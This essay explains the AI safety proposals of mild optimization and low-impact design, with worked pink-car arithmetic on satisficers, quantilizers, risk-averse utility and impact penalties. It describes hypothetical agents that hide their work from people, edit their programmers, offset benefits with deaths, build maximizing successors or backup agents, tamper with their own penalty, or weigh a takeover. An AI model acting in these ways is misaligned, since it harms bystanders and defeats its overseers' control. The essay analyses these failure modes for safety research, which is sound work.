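# Mild Optimization and Low-Impact Design: How They Differ and Why They Are Meant to Be Combined

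## Limiting what an agent changes and limiting how hard it searches

Low-impact design and mild optimization are two proposals in AI safety for keeping a powerful AI system from overdoing a limited job. Their proponents usually explain both with the example of an order to paint one car pink. A system far more capable than a human painter would have many more ways of doing this, including some that no customer would think to forbid, such as painting a million cars to be certain that at least one counts. A low-impact agent would paint the car and change little else. A mildly optimizing agent would stop looking for better plans once it had one that was good enough. An agent can have one property without the other, and either alone could still allow a disaster.

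### A limited job and a score

The pink car example belongs to the study of task-directed AI, meaning AI that carries out limited jobs for a user rather than pursuing one open-ended goal. *Task-directed AGI*, an article in the collaborative online encyclopedia Arbital, defines a task as something that a bounded amount of effort can finish within a limited region of space and time. It contrasts task-directed AI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Task-directed AI is attractive partly because its designers have less to specify. It is hard to specify a cure for cancer that doesn't kill patients or cause other damage, but it may be easier than specifying everything that people value.

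A limited job does not guarantee limited effort, because effort depends on how the agent chooses among plans. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. In the car example, it can be 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 if none does. Since no plan is certain to work, the agent ranks plans by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A plan with a 95 percent chance of producing a pink car has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so expected utility here is just the chance of success. A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small its lead over the next plan.

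The utility function here concerns the car, not the agent's camera. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the term only for objectives defined over the agent's own model of the world, not for rewards that arrive through its sensors. An agent scored on pink pixels could do well by holding a pink card in front of the lens. The rest of the example assumes that this separate problem is solved.

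### Counting the changes

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. If it tears down the neighbors' houses for materials, that is a side effect. Having somewhere to live also greatly improves the family's circumstances, but that change is the purpose of the task. Designers can add a specific penalty for wrecking nearby houses to the agent's score, but they cannot foresee every side effect that needs a penalty, and a capable agent may cause ones they missed.

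The low-impact approach tries to make an agent safe without listing every harm it should avoid. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an agent that fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods the surrounding towns. One remedy is to teach the agent that flooding towns is bad. Another is to have the agent avoid needlessly large changes of any kind, so that it fills the cauldron in some smaller way. The hope is that "big impact" is a simpler idea than "bad impact", which depends on the whole of human values. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want a general concept that would keep a powerful AI from altering the world extensively even when its goal is simple or dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, describe the same hope that an agent would have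 a reason to avoid drastic changes merely because they are large.

To limit what it changes, the agent needs an impact measure, a number for how much a plan changes the world compared with a baseline. The usual baseline is the null policy, in which the agent does nothing. The agent predicts how the world would go under the null policy and under the plan, then computes a distance between the two predictions. In the version by Armstrong and Levinstein that the MIRI agenda describes, the agent first reduces the world to a few key features, which the designers might pick by hand. It then compares the probabilities of those features under the plan and under the null policy. One candidate for the comparison is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability one would have to move, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other.

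A low-impact agent is an agent whose score falls as its measured impact rises. Arbital's *Low impact* makes the penalty proportional to the expected distance from the null policy, which gives a score of this form:

score of a plan = expected utility − λ × expected distance from the null policy

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The agent ignores its impact if λ is zero, and does nothing except minimize the penalty if λ is too high. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, treats low impact and low side effects as different in some critical respects, but both aims use a baseline world and a distance from it.

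Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented under Yudkowsky's page, doubted that impact needs its own measure. He preferred to have a human reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections, which would make avoiding them a more or less ordinary learning problem. In a similar exchange under Arbital's article on task-directed AI, a defender of the low-impact approach replied that some parts of what people want are much easier to teach than others, and that "avoid unnecessary changes, and report the large ones" is probably among the easier parts. Both sides agreed that the agent must avoid huge side effects but disagreed about how much human judgment a machine must learn before it can recognize one, an empirical question that neither argument settles. Mild optimization is relevant to both approaches, because a learned model of human approval is also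 a score, and it too may contain mistakes.

### Measuring the search

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a mild agent that paints one car pink and then stops, because nothing drives it to improve "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". The article lists about a dozen other names for the idea, of which later writers most often use "soft optimization". Mild optimization can apply to any score, whether or not the score measures impact. plex and TurnTrout (2020), two contributors to the forum LessWrong, describe it as a way to reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it.

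What a mild agent has less of is optimization pressure, or how hard a search selects. In LessWrong's *Optimization*, an optimization process is one that moves the world into otherwise improbable states by searching for plans likely to bring them about. That suggests a way of counting. Take the available plans, weighted by how common they are, and ask what fraction scores at least as well as the chosen one. The smaller the fraction, the harder the search has selected. The customary unit is the bit, and each halving of the fraction adds one:

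optimization pressure in bits = log₂(1 / fraction of plans that score at least as well)

An agent that accepts any plan in the best half applies about one bit of optimization. Choosing from the best tenth takes about 3.3 bits, from the best thousandth about 10, and from the best millionth about 20.

The formula needs a list of plans and a weight for each, and Taylor and colleagues name as an obstacle that nobody has an agreed way of producing either for an agent in the real world. Machine learning already has regularization, techniques that penalize a model for fitting its training data too closely, but nobody can add a penalty for "optimizing too hard" without first saying how to measure optimization. Taylor and colleagues point to rough forms of mildness in everyday use. Engineers stop training runs early to prevent overfitting, and game designers cap how many moves ahead a chess program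 looks so that people can enjoy playing it. In 2016 they also wrote that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked resources and capability, a safeguard they expected to weaken as the systems improved.

### Where the two ideas part

Low impact concerns how an agent scores plans, and mildness concerns how hard it searches for a high score. If designers subtract an impact penalty from a maximizer's score, the agent is still a maximizer and pursues the new total as hard as it pursued the old one. If they limit the search instead, the score may still cover only the car and leave out the agent's effects on everything else.

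Arbital's article on low impact draws the same line, between a feature of "the utility function" and a feature of "the optimization style". The difference matters when the agent can rewrite itself or build a helper. If the impact penalty is part of the agent's score, a helper that ignores impact will tend to cause changes that count against the plan of building it, so the agent generally has a reason to pass the penalty on. A mild way of choosing has no such protection. The score depends on outcomes and not on how hard anyone searched for them, so an agent that chooses mildly might build a helper that maximizes. The missing property is called reflective stability, and an agent has it if it would not replace its way of choosing with another, in itself or in a successor. The article mentions one exception on the low-impact side, a puzzle of Armstrong's in which two AIs each count their own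 impact as nearly nothing because the other would have done the job anyway.

The distinction dates from the spring of 2016 at the latest. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published his list of open problems on 15 March 2016 and revised it a month later. He calls mild optimization "related, but distinct from" low impact, because a low-impact agent might try as hard as possible to push its impact toward zero, with unwelcome results. He wants an agent that keeps its impact fairly small and stops once the job is going well enough. Arbital's unsigned article on mild optimization has much of the same wording and adds, "What we really want is both properties."

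The MIRI agenda also treats the two ideas separately before combining them. Impact measures are the sixth of its eight research topics and mild optimization is the seventh, each with its own literature and unsolved problems. At the end, the agenda states that a superintelligent system that had a limited impact, optimized mildly, and used cautious concepts of its goals would be much easier to use safely than one that literally maximizes an objective.

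The impact penalty is supposed to discourage the agent from making large changes that nobody asked for, including those that nobody thought to forbid. Mild search is meant to keep the agent from optimizing so hard that it finds and exploits any small flaw in the penalty.

### Four ways to paint a car

A small worked example makes it possible to check such claims with arithmetic. Suppose that the agent has only four plans.

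| Plan | Chance the car ends up pink | Measured impact | True harm | Share of ordinary behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint job | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Careful job with dust sheets | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.0989 |
| Paint it and stop everyone from ever noticing | 0.97 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Turn all reachable matter into pink cars and checking machinery | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001 |

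The numbers are invented to illustrate a mechanism, and others with the same pattern would work as well. The chance of a pink car is the plan's expected utility under the simple function above. Measured impact is the score from the agent's impact measure. True harm, on the same scale, is what the designers would care about if they could see it, and the agent has no access to it. The last column gives each plan's weight in ordinary behavior, so out of 10,000 plans drawn at random, 9,000 would be ordinary paint jobs and one would convert all reachable matter.

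The impact measure equals the harm for the two honest paint jobs. It understates the harm from the conversion of matter by a factor of a thousand, but this hardly matters because a score of a million is still far higher than any other plan's. The measure fails on the plan to paint the car and stop everyone from noticing, which gets the lowest impact score, 0.1, but does a thousand units of harm.

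An impact measure can easily mistake concealment for low impact. Suppose an agent paints cars pink. Under the null policy nobody sees a pink car, so nobody stares at it or rings the owner. If the agent keeps people from noticing the cars, they behave much as they would have under the null policy, and a measure based mainly on behaviour will find little difference. The measure may not track what the agent did to those people to keep them from noticing. Both founding texts contain a version of this case. Yudkowsky warns against an agent that subtly changes people's brains so that the pink cars go unnoticed, and Taylor and colleagues imagine a system with an impact penalty that uses all its resources to discreetly keep bystanders from noticing its work. Yudkowsky's *Safe impact measure* (2015) would class a measure with this flaw as unsafe, because it requires that a safe measure leave no edge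 case in which a "low impact" action destroys a great deal of value.

A plain maximizer, which scores plans only by the chance of a pink car, compares the four plans' probabilities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.999999 and chooses to convert all reachable matter. That plan's chance of success is just under 0.04 higher than the careful job's, so the agent accepts a billion units of harm for about four more successes in every hundred attempts. If the careful job had succeeded with probability 0.999998, the maximizer would have made the same choice for a gain of one in a million. Limiting the goal to one car, with no credit for a second, does not help, because another car and another checking machine can always add a little to the chance that at least one car is pink.

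The last column of the table shows how much selection each choice requires, in bits. Every plan is at least as likely to produce a pink car as the ordinary paint job, so settling for that job takes zero bits. The careful job and the plans that score above it make up a tenth of ordinary behavior, so choosing the careful job takes 3.3 bits. The plan that hides the car takes 9.8 bits, and the conversion of matter takes 13.3. The harmful plans are rare, but an agent that takes the highest-scoring plan will pick a rare plan as readily as a common one.

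### The four combinations

An agent can be low-impact, mild, both or neither, because its score and how hard it searches can vary independently. A plain maximizer is neither. Adding an impact penalty to its score makes it low-impact but not mild, so it will reduce its measured impact as far as it can, including by exploiting flaws in the measure.

The best-known candidate for mildness without low impact is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of ordinary plans. If its score counts only the paint job, it isn't penalized for choosing a plan that wrecks the neighborhood. Arbital's article on mild optimization says that a merely mild agent might find an undemanding plan that still fills galaxies with pink cars. The satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, has no fixed place in the grid because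 its rule permits mild choices without requiring them. The remaining cell is for an agent that searches mildly using a score that includes an impact penalty.

| | Not mild | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Not low impact** | Plain maximizer | Quantilizer scored on the task alone |
| **Low impact** | Maximizer with an impact penalty | Quantilizer, or another mild agent, with an impact penalty |

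## A satisficer with a limited goal

The utility function for one pink car is bounded, so no outcome can score above 1, but the bound does not limit how much work an agent puts into raising its chance of success. Arbital compares a plan with a 0.999 chance of producing at least one pink car to a plan with a 0.9999 chance. A maximizer picks the second plan even if it takes a thousand times as much effort, because effort is not part of the score.

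Suppose that the chance of failure starts at 0.001 and that each extra check on the car halves it. After n checks, the expected utility is:

1 − 0.001 × (1/2)ⁿ

The agent's estimated probability that it has met its goal rises with every check but never reaches 1, so the agent always has a reason to check again. According to Arbital, a maximizer will use all the energy it can reach if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes a little more energy. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which uses every available resource to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty.

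Designers could penalize the agent for each check. If each check subtracted one millionth of a unit of utility, the agent in this example would stop after nine, because the tenth would add slightly less than that. But the penalty, rather than the small goal, would make it stop. The agent could still use, without losing utility, any resource the designers forgot to penalize, so a list of penalties has the same weakness as a list of forbidden side effects.

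### A threshold for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" in 1956 to mean settling on an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Bostrom later suggested designing AI agents that satisfice. In the car example, a satisficer might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95.

All four plans in the earlier table pass, including the conversion of all reachable matter, so the outcome depends on which plan the search finds first. Changing the threshold does not help, because raising it to 0.98 leaves only the conversion of matter, and lowering it lets in more plans without removing that one. According to Arbital, the rule at least permits mild optimization but does not exclude extremely optimized solutions.

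Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. In Taylor and colleagues' version, someone directs a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with at least a 99.9 percent probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which may well meet that threshold. They write that satisficing would work if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones. People often think of the easy plan first, but nothing in the rule makes an artificial search do the same.

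The word "satisficer" also covers two different agents, which Armstrong (2011) distinguishes at the start of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose the target is nine paperclips. The first agent accepts any option whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine, such as a 90 percent chance of ten. As a commenter pointed out, it would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The second agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function that stops rising at nine paperclips. It rejects the long shot, which is worth almost nothing to it. But this agent is still a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and Armstrong expects it to count its paperclips obsessively, for the same reason that the car-painting agent keeps checking its car. His argument about satisficers concerns the first agent.

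### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality, where U is the utility function that both agents share:

expected U if an agent maximizes U ≥ expected U if an agent satisfices U

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with lower expected utility. (Armstrong sets aside the special case in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) So if a satisficer has found a complicated plan that passes its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer would pass too, and may be simpler if the agent can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous, unless very well-written rules keep them from using any variant of this trick.

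The inequality shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, which is weaker than the title's claim that it would prefer to. If the satisficer can pass the threshold without changing, its rule doesn't favor either option.

A commenter called BruceyB gave a case in which the rule requires a satisficer to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, since that meets her target. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

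The case depends on how Sally makes decisions. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start and keep to it, she could decide to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. She would act as a maximizer does in this game, but she could still settle for less in games where several strategies met her threshold. Another commenter objected that the example mixes the two kinds of satisficer. If Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would expect 8.5 whether or not she held out, and rewriting herself would gain her nothing. In reply to a similar objection, Armstrong said that an agent of that kind is already a maximizer. The example shows that a satisficer can have a positive reason to rewrite itself, but only when its usual way of choosing would miss the threshold and a maximizer's would meet it.

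### Approving of oneself and of others

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of choosing. A satisficer usually does, because a successor that also satisfices can meet its threshold. It is not reflectively stable because a successor that maximizes can also meet the threshold, so the satisficer has no objection to one.

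Armstrong went further in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), where he writes that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, since in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. Sally's game is one of those situations. Arbital's description applies when a satisficer can reach its threshold without modifying itself, and Armstrong's applies when it can't.

Preventing the agent from editing its own code would not remove the problem. Commenters on Armstrong's 2011 post noted that a satisficer could build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its goal. It might also build a self-copying paperclip factory, which is far from being a maximizer but still very dangerous. Arbital adds that even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a particular temperature, so an agent can add optimization pressure without building a second agent.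 The agent can also add this pressure in its own reasoning, where taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital allows an exception for an agent that runs entirely on fixed, known algorithms that satisfice, and that builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. The argument therefore depends on the agent being able to add a maximizing step somewhere, which most useful agents could do.

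A satisficer still has to choose among the plans that pass. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study decision rules that range from optimal to random and prove that many of them tend to produce power-seeking. The cause is retargetability, which means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it toward a different outcome. A satisficer that picks at random among passing options has this property. Suppose one action leads to a cherry and another leaves a choice between an apple and a banana. For each goal that favors the cherry, swapping the cherry's score with the apple's gives a goal that favors the apple, and swapping it with the banana's gives one that favors the banana. Over all such swaps, the action that keeps two options open is favored at least twice as often as the other. Because this result is a count over many possible goals, it does not settle what an agent with the goal of one pink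 car would do. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much such theorems can establish about existential risk from AI.

An upper limit would remove some of the incentive to maximize. Armstrong's 2017 post describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds. In general it would not turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility function, because a maximizer might overshoot the upper bound. With bounds of 0.95 and 0.965, the agent in the car example would have to choose one of the two honest paint jobs. But the bounds don't restrict how the agent reaches that range. A longer list of plans might include one that converts all reachable matter and then spoils the result 4 percent of the time, for an expected utility of 0.96. Armstrong offers the design as an illustration and says it is not directly useful for anything.

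### Diminishing returns

Designers can also change what the agent values, so that each additional unit of something adds less utility than the last. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value money, computing power and other resources in this way. Such a system would be risk-averse. It would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. They recommend this utility function, where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse it is to risk:

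u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Their main example uses α = 0.01. The proposal is meant as an extra line of defense in case an AI system turns out to have goals that its developers did not intend. Suppose that such a system thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the world, and that it would be left with nothing if it failed. Because utility never exceeds 1, the attempt is worth at most 0.5, however much there is to win. Suppose also that its developers offer x dollars for cooperation and that the system gives them only a 51 percent chance of paying. It will cooperate if:

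0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. A risk-neutral system with the same chance of success would want more than half of the universe's resources, even if it fully trusted the offer.

The bargain works only if the system assigns a higher probability to being paid than to a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that this may fail for extremely powerful systems, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first and use their work to align later systems. Too much risk aversion is a different problem, because a system with a much higher α would choose to steal $10 with 99 percent certainty over cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394.

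The proposal has an advantage over satisficing because its aversion to risk is part of the utility function, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no evident reason to give it up. Forethought argues that such an agent is immune to the usual "money pumps", series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off. The agent also does not become bolder as it gets richer or when it faces the same gamble many times. These points support the claim that the preference is reflectively stable, though a real system could only approximate that preference.

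An agent with diminishing utility still searches as hard as before. Forethought warns that diminishing utility does not mean diminishing motivation. The utility function determines which gambles the agent prefers, not how hard it works for the next dollar, and Thornley and MacAskill would like to train AI systems to work equally hard whether they have $10 or $1,000. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about quantilizers, one of the two replied that the idea was similar in spirit but different in important ways. For example, diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximizing expected utility. He also considered how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

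Another reader of the newsletter thought that diminishing returns were needed to stop AI systems from using up the world's resources, after finishing a task, to be sure that they had measured the result correctly. The pink car example is a counterexample, since the agent's utility function has the sharpest diminishing returns possible, with the first car worth 1 and every later car worth nothing. Risk aversion can even make an agent spend more. Suppose that an agent with α = 0.01 has $4,000 and faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all. The average loss is less than half a cent, yet the agent would pay $2,000 to remove the risk, because its last $2,000 adds only about two billionths of a unit of utility. Forethought gives a related example, in which an agent gives up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many paperclips that it likes in order to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000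 paperclips that it dislikes.

Whether developers can train this preference into a system is still uncertain. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. They then tested the models on questions in new formats, such as a decision within a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original question format. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion.

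These tests use hypothetical payoffs, and a real chance to take over the world would be far outside anything in training. In a forum discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse in that situation. Current frontier models are also far less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 percent at $10 million. An agent with α = 0.01 would give up nearly all of the gamble's average value at that scale, taking $70 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $10 million.

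## A low-impact agent that minimizes its impact as far as it can

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to leave the rest of the world alone. Satisficing and risk aversion change how the agent values success at its task, but they don't give it that reason. Armstrong and Levinstein build their penalty from a baseline, a summary of the world, a distance between two predicted futures, and a weight.

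### Building the penalty

Their baseline is a strict version of the null policy, a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world some probability, they would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The running agent can then compare what it expects, given that the signal arrived, with what it would expect if the signal had failed. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box to hide that it is running, so that its existence doesn't change how people behave.

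A world with a running AI always differs from a world without one in the position of some atoms, so the agent has to compare summaries of the two. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein expect to need millions or even billions of variables, but nobody has to measure them, because the agent only estimates how likely each combination of values is. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The penalty has to deter the AI before it gains that power, because an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked.

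One of their candidates for the distance R is the largest gap in probability for any single combination of values V:

R = max over V of |P(V, given that the AI is on) − P(V, given that the AI is off)|

If some combination has a 30 percent chance with the AI on and a 10 percent chance with it off, and no other gap is larger, R is 0.2. The choice of distance matters. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of a million combinations, all equally likely, and with the AI in one of a different million, also equally likely. The two futures have nothing in common, but the largest gap is only one in a million. In an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered adding up the gaps instead, which would give the highest possible value in this case.

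As before, a plan's score is its task value minus λ times its measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein require the task value to have an upper limit, so that a huge success can't justify a huge impact. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent can always do nothing and incur no penalty, so if the task value lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. With λ set to 0.01, it would never accept a measured impact above 100.

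The measured impact is supposed to have no upper limit. The largest-gap formula fails this condition because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. At a weight of 0.01, the formula would subtract at most 0.01 from any plan's score. In the car example, converting all reachable matter gains almost 0.04 over the careful job, so this penalty is too small to deter it.

### The four plans with a penalty

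The measured impacts in the car example have no such ceiling. With a weight of 0.01, the scores are:

| Plan | Task value | Measured impact | Score | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint job | 0.95 | 3 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Careful job with dust sheets | 0.96 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Paint it and stop everyone from ever noticing | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.969 | 1,000 |
| Turn all reachable matter into pink cars and checking machinery | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | about −9,999 | 1,000,000,000 |

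The penalty works as intended on the plan to convert matter, which falls from first place to last. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest remaining score, which is to paint the car and stop everyone from noticing. This does a millionth of the harm of the plain maximizer's plan, but a thousand times as much as the careful job. If the impact measure had counted this plan's true harm of 1,000, the score would have been 0.97 − 10 = −9.03. Once a penalty rules out the best plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that the penalty fails to cover. Arbital calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked neighbor."

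Changing the weight does not help. Hiding the car has a higher task value and a lower measured impact than the careful job, so it scores higher at every weight, and its lead grows as the weight rises. The agent hides the car at every weight between about 0.00000003 and 9.7. Below that range, it goes back to converting all reachable matter. Above that range, it does nothing, because no plan scores above zero.

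Armstrong and Levinstein consider it unsafe to find the weight by trial, starting with one so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. Designers might take a million steps in which nothing happens, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. In the car example, the first plan to appear as the weight falls is the concealment, whose measured impact is only 0.1. Without that plan on the list, the careful job would win at any weight between about 0.00000004 and 0.96, but this single mismeasured plan, which makes up a thousandth of ordinary behavior, removes that entire range.

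### Rare plans and bad rankings

If the search stopped at the best tenth of ordinary behavior, it would seldom lead to the concealment, even though the measure would be just as flawed. Mild optimization can reduce the harm from this kind of flaw because the harm comes from plans that are rare in ordinary behavior.

Other flaws distort the comparison between ordinary plans. An agent that barely searches still chooses by the distorted score, so a milder search leaves the flaw in place. The test is whether an agent that took any plan from the better half of ordinary behavior would already be in trouble. Arbital and Armstrong and Levinstein list many ways for an impact penalty to fail without dividing them like this. Applied to the best-known failures, the test gives:

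| Failure | Effect on the penalty | Does it take a hard search? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing the result | People behave as if the agent had done nothing | Yes |
| Offsetting a cure with other deaths | Death statistics return to their old level | Yes |
| Freezing the surroundings | The world stays close to the predicted baseline | Yes |
| Working with a backup agent | The backup would have done the job anyway | Only if the agent has to build the backup |
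| A denominator near zero | Remote possibilities carry enormous penalties | The ranking is wrong at any pressure, but extreme effort takes a hard search |
| Penalizing the intended benefits | Every successful plan counts as high-impact | No |
| A measure at its maximum | Every act counts as equally large | No |

### Forcing the world back to its baseline

The penalty falls whenever the world moves closer to what it would have been without the agent. An agent can achieve this by leaving things alone or by acting again to cancel the effects of its earlier actions. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a house for its operator. Living there would affect the operator's life and career and the local economy for years, and all of this counts as impact. The agent may therefore get a lower impact score by building the house and keeping the operator out. This plan is simple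 to carry out, but finding it takes a lot of selection, because very few plans for building someone a house include locking that person out.

Offsetting cancels an action's effect on a total. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the Earth's yearly death statistics where they were. If the cure saved a million people a year, a million others would have to die. The number of deaths would then match the number expected under the null policy, which is the comparison the impact measure makes.

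A different baseline removes some of this incentive. Naiff and Goel distinguish a world in which the agent never acted from one in which it stops acting now. If impact is measured against the second world, the effects of past actions are already part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by reversing them. But stopping now can be disastrous, as it would be for a self-driving car entering a bend. An agent that commits to a whole plan at once can still offset one part of it with another. Designers also don't want to rule out all offsetting, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

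Stasis is the same incentive applied to everything around the agent. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicted that any impact measure built on summaries would lead the AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects, the small disturbances that grow into large ones.

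The reply was that the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing, so it would not deploy the nanotechnology if deployment itself reliably incurred a penalty greater than the task's value. In response, Armstrong proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation in any variable at any moment. An AI that seized control and tidied up afterwards would still be penalized for the seizure. That would deter the takeover if at least one variable registered it, but Armstrong conceded that the argument fails otherwise. A maximizer would look for a takeover that no variable registers, whereas a mild agent would be unlikely to come across one.

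### Backup agents and runaway penalties

In Armstrong's puzzle of the two AIs, each rates its own impact as close to zero because the other would finish the job without it. Together they may have a very large impact. If the designers supplied both agents, this happens however hard the agents optimize, because the impact penalty is close to zero for every plan, including ordinary ones.

A single agent could also create this situation for itself. In Arbital's version, the agent builds a backup during its first task. This seems harmless because the two agents then take the steps that the first would have taken alone. By the second task, both agents rate themselves as harmless. Few ordinary plans for painting a car include building a second AI, so the agent would have to search harder to find this one. Designers could make the agent count the backup's effect on later tasks, but an agent that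 minimizes its impact across tasks has new reasons to interfere. It might set up a weather-control system so that its future actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it smaller jobs.

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use a similar gap. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each compute one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob's counts only worlds in which Alice is off. In those worlds the laser lacks a coordinate and misses, so each AI's answer has almost no impact by its own measure. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser deflects the asteroid, while each AI still has a reason to avoid other drastic actions. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move around and see each other working, because each would then have to act as if the other were off despite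 seeing that it is on.

The denominator problem arises when an impact penalty has the form X/Y and Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, making the penalty enormous. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky objected to the denominator when someone wrote such a penalty on a whiteboard. If a scenario has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and carries a penalty of 10³⁰, it adds 10¹⁰ to the expected penalty, which far exceeds the value of any car the agent might be asked to paint. An agent with this penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities. The remedy is to keep the penalty from growing faster than the probability shrinks. A mild agent would avoid the boundless effort, but its ranking of plans would still depend on improbable disasters and hardly at all on the paint job, so it would be harmless but not very useful for painting cars.

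The agent might also tamper with the probability estimates it uses to compute the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if it modified the part of itself that makes these estimates. They are not fully reassured by the fact that a low-impact agent has a reason to pass its penalty on to its successors. If the designers had loosely defined the penalty as the output of a particular device, the agent could lower the penalty by altering the device. The penalty passes safely to successors only if the definition of impact stays fixed while the agent changes. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper may be stronger here than in ordinary reward tampering, because controlling its own world model also helps an agent achieve things in the real world.

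### Penalizing the point of the task

Every working cancer cure has large effects because patients live longer, hospitals lose income, and the population grows. Suppose one plan cures cancer with a task value of 0.9 and an unavoidable measured impact of 200. Another, equally common plan almost certainly fails, with a task value of 0.1 and an impact of 5. With a weight of 0.01 on impact, the cure scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and the failure scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. An agent that picks the higher-scoring plan applies only one bit of selection, but it still picks the one that will almost certainly fail. Searching less hard does not help, because the score ranks the failing plan above the cure.

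Armstrong and Levinstein point out that such a penalty may rule out useful work even when the task is small. People might report that the AI had done something, and the news could affect AI development, economic policy and philosophy. If the agent can predict those effects, every useful act counts as high-impact, and no penalty weight that allows useful work is safe.

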